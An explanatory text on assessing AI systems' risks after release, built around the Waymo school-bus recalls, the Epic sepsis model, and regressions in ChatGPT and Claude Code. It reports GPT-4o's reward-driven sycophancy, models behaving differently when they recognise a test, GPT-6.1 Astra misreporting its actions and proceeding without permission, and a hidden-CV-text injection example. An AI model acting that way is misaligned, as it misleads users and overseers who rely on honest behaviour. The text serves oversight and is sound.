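# Assessing the Risks of AI Systems After Release, and Training the People Who Do It

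## What it means to assess an AI system's risks after release

Assessing an AI system's risks after release means finding out what harm the system does or could do now that people are using it, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Developers commonly test their systems before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and the results go out of date as uses, users and software change. Assessment after release starts from those results and corrects them with evidence that only real use can supply. Assessors may work for the company that built the system, an organisation that uses it, an outside body or a regulator.

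A case from road transport illustrates what they look for. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its driving software passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a record from the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The next month Waymo released a new version that predicted the movements of other road users differently. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

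NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account. The fault came to light on the street after the August release, with the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

### The basic terms

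An *AI system* is a model together with the software, data, safeguards and procedures through which people use it. For example, a Waymo car can consult a remote human agent when it encounters an unclear situation, and this procedure is as much a part of the system as the driving model is.

The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Waymo is both, which made its task easier than most. It owned every affected car and knew which software each one was running. A company that sells its system to hundreds of customers often lacks this information. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the same distinction and does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

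*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A car that drives past a stopped school bus will usually hit nobody, but the risk can still be high because the rare bad outcome is the death of a child.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides *risk assessment* into identification, which finds possible sources of harm, and analysis, which evaluates their likelihood and severity. Someone then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and for a system already in use, that judgement has immediate consequences.

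*Monitoring* means collecting measurements and reports about a system in use. The assessment is a judgement that draws on this evidence. An *audit* is a systematic examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the work being examined. Not everyone in the field distinguishes these terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement after deployment, including evaluation, and one practitioner consulted for the paper asked how monitoring differed from an audit.

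The school-bus case shows the difference between monitoring and assessment. Waymo's staff were monitoring when they picked up the event of 22 September and later noticed that such events were becoming more frequent. Assessment began when the company's Field Safety Committee started to analyse how much danger the behaviour added. As part of that assessment, before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board weighed the matter against the rate at which human drivers wrongly pass school buses.

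In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and its safety case programme, through which Waymo sets out its argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. TÜV SÜD compared Waymo's policies and practices with published industry guidance and, for the safety case, with an international standard. It also interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote operation. It found that both programmes conformed.

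Two months later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote agent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that nobody was hurt and that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The incident does not prove the audit wrong, because TÜV SÜD had checked whether Waymo's procedures matched good industry practice. Monitoring has to measure how often agents give a wrong answer, and an assessor has to judge how much a wrong answer matters.

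An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official and public definitions, which differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, and so does the AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". California's law on the most advanced models mostly requires harm as well, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, where this materially increases catastrophic risk. A definition that requires harm can leave out events such as one in Atlanta in September 2025, when a Waymo car drove around a school bus close to pupils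 who were getting off.

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes earlier test results unreliable. It can occur even when the provider changes nothing. The school-bus fault was not drift, because Waymo had changed the software while the buses and streets stayed the same.

### Six kinds of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that divides monitoring into six categories. An invented example will help to tell them apart. A company (the provider) sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and many employers (the deployers) use it.

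| Category | What it measures | Invented example: the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The provider checks whether applicants with high rankings still do well at interview |
| Operations | Whether the infrastructure gives a steady service | An employer logs how often the tool fails to return a ranking on time |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality | An employer counts how often recruiters accept a ranking without opening the CVs |
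| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | The provider searches CVs for hidden text that tells the model to rank the applicant first |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | An employer checks that applicants received every notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that spread widely beyond the single use | The provider studies whether the same people are losing out at every employer that uses the tool |

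Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. When a recruiter accepts rankings without reading them, that is a human-factors problem, and it is also a compliance problem wherever the law requires a human to make the decision.

The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, and to help develop the draft it had three language models propose groupings of the abstracts. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025. In two small ones, it asked 33 people from federal agencies and 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society open-ended questions about monitoring. The third had 157 participants, including companies that build, host, use or test AI systems. They developed their own categories before seeing the team's draft and commenting on it. Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme,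 and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Neither covered operations or compliance much. These counts reflect what people chose to discuss, and the team found many of the papers through participants' suggestions and other papers' references, so the counts are better evidence of what the field pays attention to than of where harm occurs.

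The main finding is that the practice is still young, with best practices, validated methods and shared terminology that Rao and colleagues call "nascent". Participants agreed that monitoring was needed but had no common standard to measure it against, and one said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also left open who should do the monitoring, and reported trouble finding qualified staff. The six categories are therefore best used as a checklist for spotting what a plan has left out. They do not cover how to take the measurements or how bad a result has to be before someone should act.

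### Where the practice comes from

Other fields have watched their products in use for much longer, and AI assessment borrows from at least three of them.

Adverse event reporting comes from medicine. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms from drugs, vaccines and devices to a public body, which can see patterns that no single clinic would notice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes this as a model for AI. It notes that a reporting system has to specify which events are reportable, and that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward.

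Reports alone can mislead, however. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, but warns that a more harmful AI system can look like a more widely used one. To tell them apart, assessors have to estimate exposure, meaning how much each system is used, separately from harm. Suppose one CV tool draws 30 complaints after ranking a million applicants, and another draws 10 after ranking 20,000. Although the first tool drew three times as many complaints, the second's rate of complaints per applicant is nearly 17 times as high.

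Even in medicine, the practice of monitoring products after release has only partly carried over to AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some AI software as a medical device, subject to surveillance after it goes on sale. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

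The idea that a maker stays responsible after the sale, and must correct what turns out to be dangerous, comes from product safety. The AI Act follows this tradition. Under the Act, the purpose of post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, and a recall can mean disabling a system as well as returning it to the provider. One of the Act's recitals adds that such monitoring is key for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A software recall may not require returning the product. Waymo, for example, had repaired every vehicle over the air, at its own expense, before it filed the recall report.

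Software operations contributed continuous measurement and speed. Rao and colleagues trace this to DevOps, which took shape by about 2008 and in which teams build automated tests and monitoring into their routine for writing and releasing software. MLOps later did the same for machine learning. Waymo's repair, which reached the last car 18 days after the decision to send it, comes from this tradition. But Rao and colleagues caution that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. For example, a dashboard can show within seconds that a CV tool has stopped responding, but it can't show that the tool has begun to rank good applicants too low unless someone has first worked out how to measure that.

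### The assessment cycle

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as comparing real-world outcomes with earlier risk analyses and watching for new risks. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) adds that organisations must be able to observe systems in use, detect harm, preserve evidence, notify those affected, and alter or withdraw a system that fails. In practice, the work has six steps.

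1. **Plan.** The assessor starts from the earlier risk analysis and decides what to measure, whose reports to gather and which *triggers* to set. A trigger is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that obliges the assessor to reassess.
2. **Collect.** Measurements come in from the system, and reports come in from people.
3. **Detect.** The assessor looks for a change or a pattern that the earlier analysis did not predict. At Waymo this was the rising rate of events around school buses.
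4. **Re-estimate.** The assessor works out afresh how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to act chooses whether to leave the system alone, repair it, restrict it or withdraw it, and whom to tell.
6. **Check the result.** The assessor finds out whether the action worked, and revises the plan.

Much of what arrives in the second step comes from outsiders. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known event, but a media report led NHTSA to open its investigation in October 2025. An Atlanta television station had aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). The Austin school district kept its own count of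 such events, which stood at 19 when NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had put a suitable fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The sixth step is easy to skip because the problem seems to be solved by then. On 9 November 2026, almost a year after the recall, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. Most of the school-bus violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported Waymo's response that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

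That is some evidence of improvement, but citations are a weak measure. The first event on Waymo's list brought no citation, so a stretch without citations may still contain violations. Later events could also have different causes. In Austin that January, the car stopped and sent a query about the signals, and a person at the remote desk gave the wrong answer. An assessor who kept watching only for the August fault could report that the repair had held and still miss the next car to pass a bus. The next round's plan would have to cover the remote desk as well.

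## Why an assessment made before release goes out of date

Any assessment made before release covers one version of a system, on inputs that the testers chose. Some of its conclusions are wrong at release because the tests were too few or too unlike real use, and others become wrong later when the system, its users or their surroundings change. Similarly, the 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025 were poor evidence of how the August software would respond to a stopped school bus.

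### Failures too rare for a test to show

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the system fails with probability p on each test, the chance that all 10,000 tests pass is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000, and lower when p is higher, so the provider can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

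At a million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures daily.

| Tests run, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

These figures are ceilings. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot establish that.

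In the invented example, the provider of the CV-screening tool runs it on 10,000 old CVs and finds no case where it loses part of an applicant's work history. Employers then put 20,000 CVs a day through it. Up to six applicants a day could still lose part of their record, and because they would be spread over many employers, no single employer is likely to notice a pattern.

Rao and colleagues point out that the outputs of many AI systems can vary even when the input stays the same. If an input causes a failure one time in 100, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of missing the failure.

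### Tests that do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses, which they seldom are. Suppose 1% of uses are of a kind the testers never tried, and the system fails in 5% of those. At a million uses a day, that is 500 failures a day, well above the supposed ceiling of 300. Another 100,000 tests of the old kind would lower the calculated ceiling, but the 500 failures would still occur.

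On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, handled sessions resumed after more than an hour. The tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a fault made it do so at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trial use by staff. But the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

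The Epic Sepsis Model is an older case with more at stake. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a high score sets off an alert.

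Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on its own hospital's records, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The team used a definition of sepsis close to the one US health authorities use, and it discarded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays (2,552). The model's AUC was 0.63. It set off alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.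 The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why the study's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened. In effect, it had tested whether the model could predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted warning of the cases that clinicians were missing. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

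The first version of the Epic sepsis model included antibiotics in its inputs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect the model was partly picking up the doctors' own judgement. The model also did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A sound test at one hospital would therefore have been weak evidence of how well the model would work at another.

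In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly what Epic had found in its own tests. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

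False alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch that share was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or send many needless alerts. Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

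### Changes in users or surroundings

Even a test that closely resembles real use can go out of date, because the world changes. When COVID-19 reached US hospitals in early 2020, the Epic sepsis model sent many more alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

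The team did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have caused problems, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease. Nobody had changed the model, but an assessment from 2019 no longer described its behaviour on the wards.

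Assessments don't go out of date on a fixed schedule. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tracked the second version of the model weekly at a group of nine hospitals from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. An assessor who repeats every test once a year may do unnecessary work when little has changed and react far too late when conditions change suddenly, as they did in 2020.

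### People adapting to the system

Introducing an AI system can change the behaviour that the tests measured. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted those two orders as a suspected infection, and a suspected infection together with failing organs as sepsis. The alert can therefore help create the case it predicted, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. But if the doctor acts on a correct alert and prevents the organ damage, the records will show a false alarm, and the model will look less accurate than it is.

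Wong, Currey and colleagues list the first of these problems as a limitation of their study, but give two reasons to think it was small. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been responding to alerts from the old one. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

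Adaptation can also be deliberate. In the invented example, applicants discover that the CV-screening tool favours CVs that repeat the wording of the job advertisement, and they start using chatbots to copy that wording. The provider had tested the tool on CVs written before it existed, in which similar wording was a fair sign of relevant experience, but a year later it mostly shows that an applicant knows what the tool favours.

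### Changes to the model, its tools or its instructions

Providers often update a model without changing its name, so an old test result may describe a model that nobody can use any more. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. The last update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

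OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of the April update. In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to favour responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was also trying out fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

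Before release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test partly measured thumbs-up ratings, so it was a poor way to catch a model that had become too eager to please. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

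OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and several of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this "the wrong call".

Users quickly found what the tests had missed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous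 version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault reached a great many people in even a few days.

A system can also get worse while the model stays the same. The idle-session bug was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 without changing the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader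 set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line on 20 April.

The harm was mild compared with GPT-4o's, but the faults were harder to find. Each fault affected different users at different times, so reports of them were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

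### Uses nobody listed

Before release, assessors usually write down what a system is for and test it for that purpose, but users can do other things with it, including deliberately misusing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the methods for anticipating deliberate misuse as immature and says most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Harm can also come from well-meaning uses that became common after the list was written. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Most of the safety tests that could block a release concerned malicious users. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine has no malicious intent, but a flattering answer could seriously harm them.

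In the invented example, a retailer that bought the CV-screening tool for recruitment has to cut jobs, and a manager uses the tool to rank existing staff for redundancy. The provider never tested the tool for this use. Long-serving employees may not have updated their CVs for 15 years, and the tool could rank them last for that reason alone. Unless the retailer mentions the new use or the provider looks for it, the provider's risk assessment will still cover only recruitment.

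### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. A model might recognize a test by a made-up company name, for example, or an unusually tidy task.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is, and running more tests of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. The 10,000 clean runs in the earlier calculation would then give no information about the failure rate in ordinary use. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that the model is being tested. They can compare the results with records of what the model does in real work.

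### The objection that users become the test subjects

A company could use the fact that tests can never find everything as an excuse to release its system and let the public find the faults. Information Matters' *Ship it then apologize* (2026) accuses AI companies of releasing widely, discovering the problem in public within days, pulling back, apologising, and then doing the same with the next release. The article focuses on who is harmed. Often they are people who never agreed to take part, and some of the damage is permanent.

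Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, shows how serious this can be. In late 2025 and early 2026, some users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which spread on X. xAI restricted image editing in mid-January (Reuters, *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*, 2026). This could limit new images, but it could not retrieve copies people had already saved.

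People could have foreseen this without evidence from real use, because apps that undress people in photographs already existed. So regulators have asked what X did beforehand. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission is checking whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

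Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the provider cannot take back or repair those copies. A later assessment may still help to warn people.

The objection is right about weak testing, and the other cases also support it. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, which its rules already discouraged, and its testers had given it a warning. Anthropic found the effect of its new instruction as soon as it ran a broader set of tests. Epic could have measured its model against the cases that clinicians were missing. In each case, users or patients were exposed to a problem that someone could have checked for earlier.

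Assessment has to continue after release, in addition to thorough testing beforehand. If a system is used a million times a day, ruling out more than one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would not cover next year's users or next month's update. The remaining failures will reach users, who are worse off if nobody is watching for them. How much a provider may leave until after release depends on the harm. A provider can reasonably wait to learn from use about clumsy answers that users will report and an engineer can correct within a day. It has to deal before release with sexual images of children, or with dangerous abilities in a model whose weights it is about to publish.

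Testing before release can still stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In its 2025 post, OpenAI had said it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch, and had promised to change this.

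Providers and deployers can also learn from real conditions while exposing fewer people. With a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a release limited to 10,000 uses a day would produce about three failures daily instead of 300. A silent trial exposes even fewer people. Before deciding whether to use the second Epic model, the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied let it score patients in 198,494 visits and hid the scores from clinicians. An employer could likewise have the invented CV-screening tool rank real applicants while recruiters decide without seeing the rankings. But such a trial can't show how recruiters will behave once they see the rankings, or how applicants will rewrite their CVs. The employer can learn that only by using the tool on people who need a job and had no say in how the employer would screen them.

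## Planning what to watch and collecting reports from use

Every risk assessment made before release depends on assumptions about how the system will behave and how people will use it. A monitoring plan sets out how the assessor will find out if one of those assumptions is false. Without a plan, staff tend to measure whatever the software already records. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

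### Turning assumptions into a plan

The assessor goes through the earlier assessment and lists every assumption that has to be true for the risk to be acceptable. Some will be missing from the document because they seemed obvious. For example, an assessment may rate the harm from a bad ranking as low because a recruiter will notice it, without stating that recruiters read the CVs. The list should also cover what people are not supposed to do with the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* stresses that planning has to look beyond intended uses to foreseeable misuse.

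Each assumption then gets four entries. The *signal* is a measurement or report that would look different if the assumption were false. The *threshold* is the value at which someone has to act. The *responsible person* is a named individual who receives the signal and can act on it. The *action* is what that person does first.

The assessor should set the threshold and the action it triggers in advance, because a bad number is easy to explain away. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. The provider measures both danger and protection. If the danger reaches a set level, the protection must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the provider must pause development or deployment.

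In the invented example, 400 employers use the CV-screening tool to process 20,000 CVs a day. The tool ranks the applicants for each vacancy, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. Recruiters can also type instructions, such as "give more weight to night-shift experience". The provider tested the tool on 10,000 old CVs and judged the risk acceptable. The table shows five assumptions behind that judgement, and its figures are also invented.

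| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Responsible person | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reads the whole CV | Each week, reviewers compare 300 CVs with what the tool extracted from them | One CV with missing work history | Provider's head of quality | Check 3,000 more CVs from the same week |
| The tool ranks suitable applicants high | Each month, experienced recruiters judge 200 applicants without seeing the rankings | Agreement with the tool below 80% (88% before release) | Provider's lead data scientist | Find the types of job where agreement fell and warn those employers |
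| The tool does not put women or men at a disadvantage | Monthly impact ratio | Below 0.85 | Provider's head of risk | Look for the cause, and ask employers to review low-ranked applicants by hand |
| Recruiters read a CV before rejecting it | Share of rejected applicants whose CV a recruiter opened | Below 70% in any week | Employer's head of recruitment | Hide each ranking until the recruiter has opened the CV |
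| Employers use the tool only for recruitment | Typed instructions or complaints that mention existing staff | One confirmed case | Provider's customer manager | Call the employer that day and block the use until someone has assessed it |

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 20% of men and 16% of women reach the top ten for their vacancy, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is below the threshold.

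A threshold of one faulty CV should seldom be reached unless the failure rate has risen. The provider's tests had put the rate at no more than about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a weekly sample of 300 would include a faulty CV in only about one week in 12. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the sample would have a 95% chance of including a faulty CV in the first week. If the rate rose only to 1 in 1,000, twenty applicants a day would lose part of their record, but the sample would have just a 26% chance of including a faulty CV in any one week, and about a 70% chance over four weeks. To detect such a rise sooner, the provider would have to review more CVs each week.

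Thresholds can also make a measure less reliable. If an employer tells its recruiters to open at least 70% of CVs, some will open them and close them unread. Workshop participants described this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The employer could also record how long each CV stays open, or occasionally ask recruiters to explain a rejection.

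The responsible person should not be the only one who sees the numbers. The head of quality, for instance, may have approved the update that caused the fault. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models deals with this by dividing responsibility for the most serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the example, the head of quality could own the risk of misread CVs while a separate team collects the measurements, an internal auditor checks the work of both, and the board oversees it. A provider with ten employees can't fill four roles, but it can send the weekly figures to a second person.

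### When to reassess

A scheduled trigger requires the assessor to reassess at fixed intervals, whatever the measurements show. This catches slow changes that never cross a threshold and makes someone check whether the plan still lists the right assumptions. An event-based trigger requires the assessor to reassess as soon as a specific event happens. For the CV-screening tool, these events could include a new version of the underlying model, the first customer in a new country, a doubling of use, or a complaint alleging serious harm.

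Events outside the software can also make an AI system less accurate, and a trigger tied only to software updates would miss them. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, gives the hypothetical example of a university that uses AI to predict students' results and then starts teaching many courses in Chinese. If the system takes no account of language skills, it will misjudge students who are good at mathematics but cannot follow the lectures.

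Standards and laws already set some triggers for assessment. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, requires impact assessments both at planned intervals and when the organisation plans significant changes. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how and when to carry out those assessments across a system's life, but does not require a particular interval.

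The AI Act has a narrower trigger, the "substantial modification". The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A provider relying on this definition alone would have no reason to reassess when applicants learn to copy the wording of job advertisements, because the tool itself has not changed.

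How often to check is unsettled. Rao and colleagues list it as an open problem, along with when it is safe to stop, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" But an assessor can choose a reasonable frequency based on the volume of use, the severity of the harm and the speed of change.

The more a system is used, the more people a fault can affect before a check finds it. Suppose an update makes the CV-screening tool misrank 1% of applicants, or 200 people a day. A daily check would find the fault after it had affected about 200 people, a weekly check after up to 1,400, and a monthly check after up to 6,000. A provider may therefore need to check more often simply because the tool is used more.

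Severity depends partly on whether anyone can still undo the harm. If vacancies stay open for three weeks, an employer who finds a fault in the ranking of applicants within a week can still correct it and send a late invitation to interview. After a month, someone else has the job. The interval between checks should be shorter than the time available for a remedy. Where no remedy exists, as with a death, the checks have to come before the harm.

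The speed of change also limits how far apart checks can be. If the provider updates the model every two weeks, a quarterly test will cover only about one version in six. Applicants' habits change over months, so a monthly comparison is probably enough to track them.

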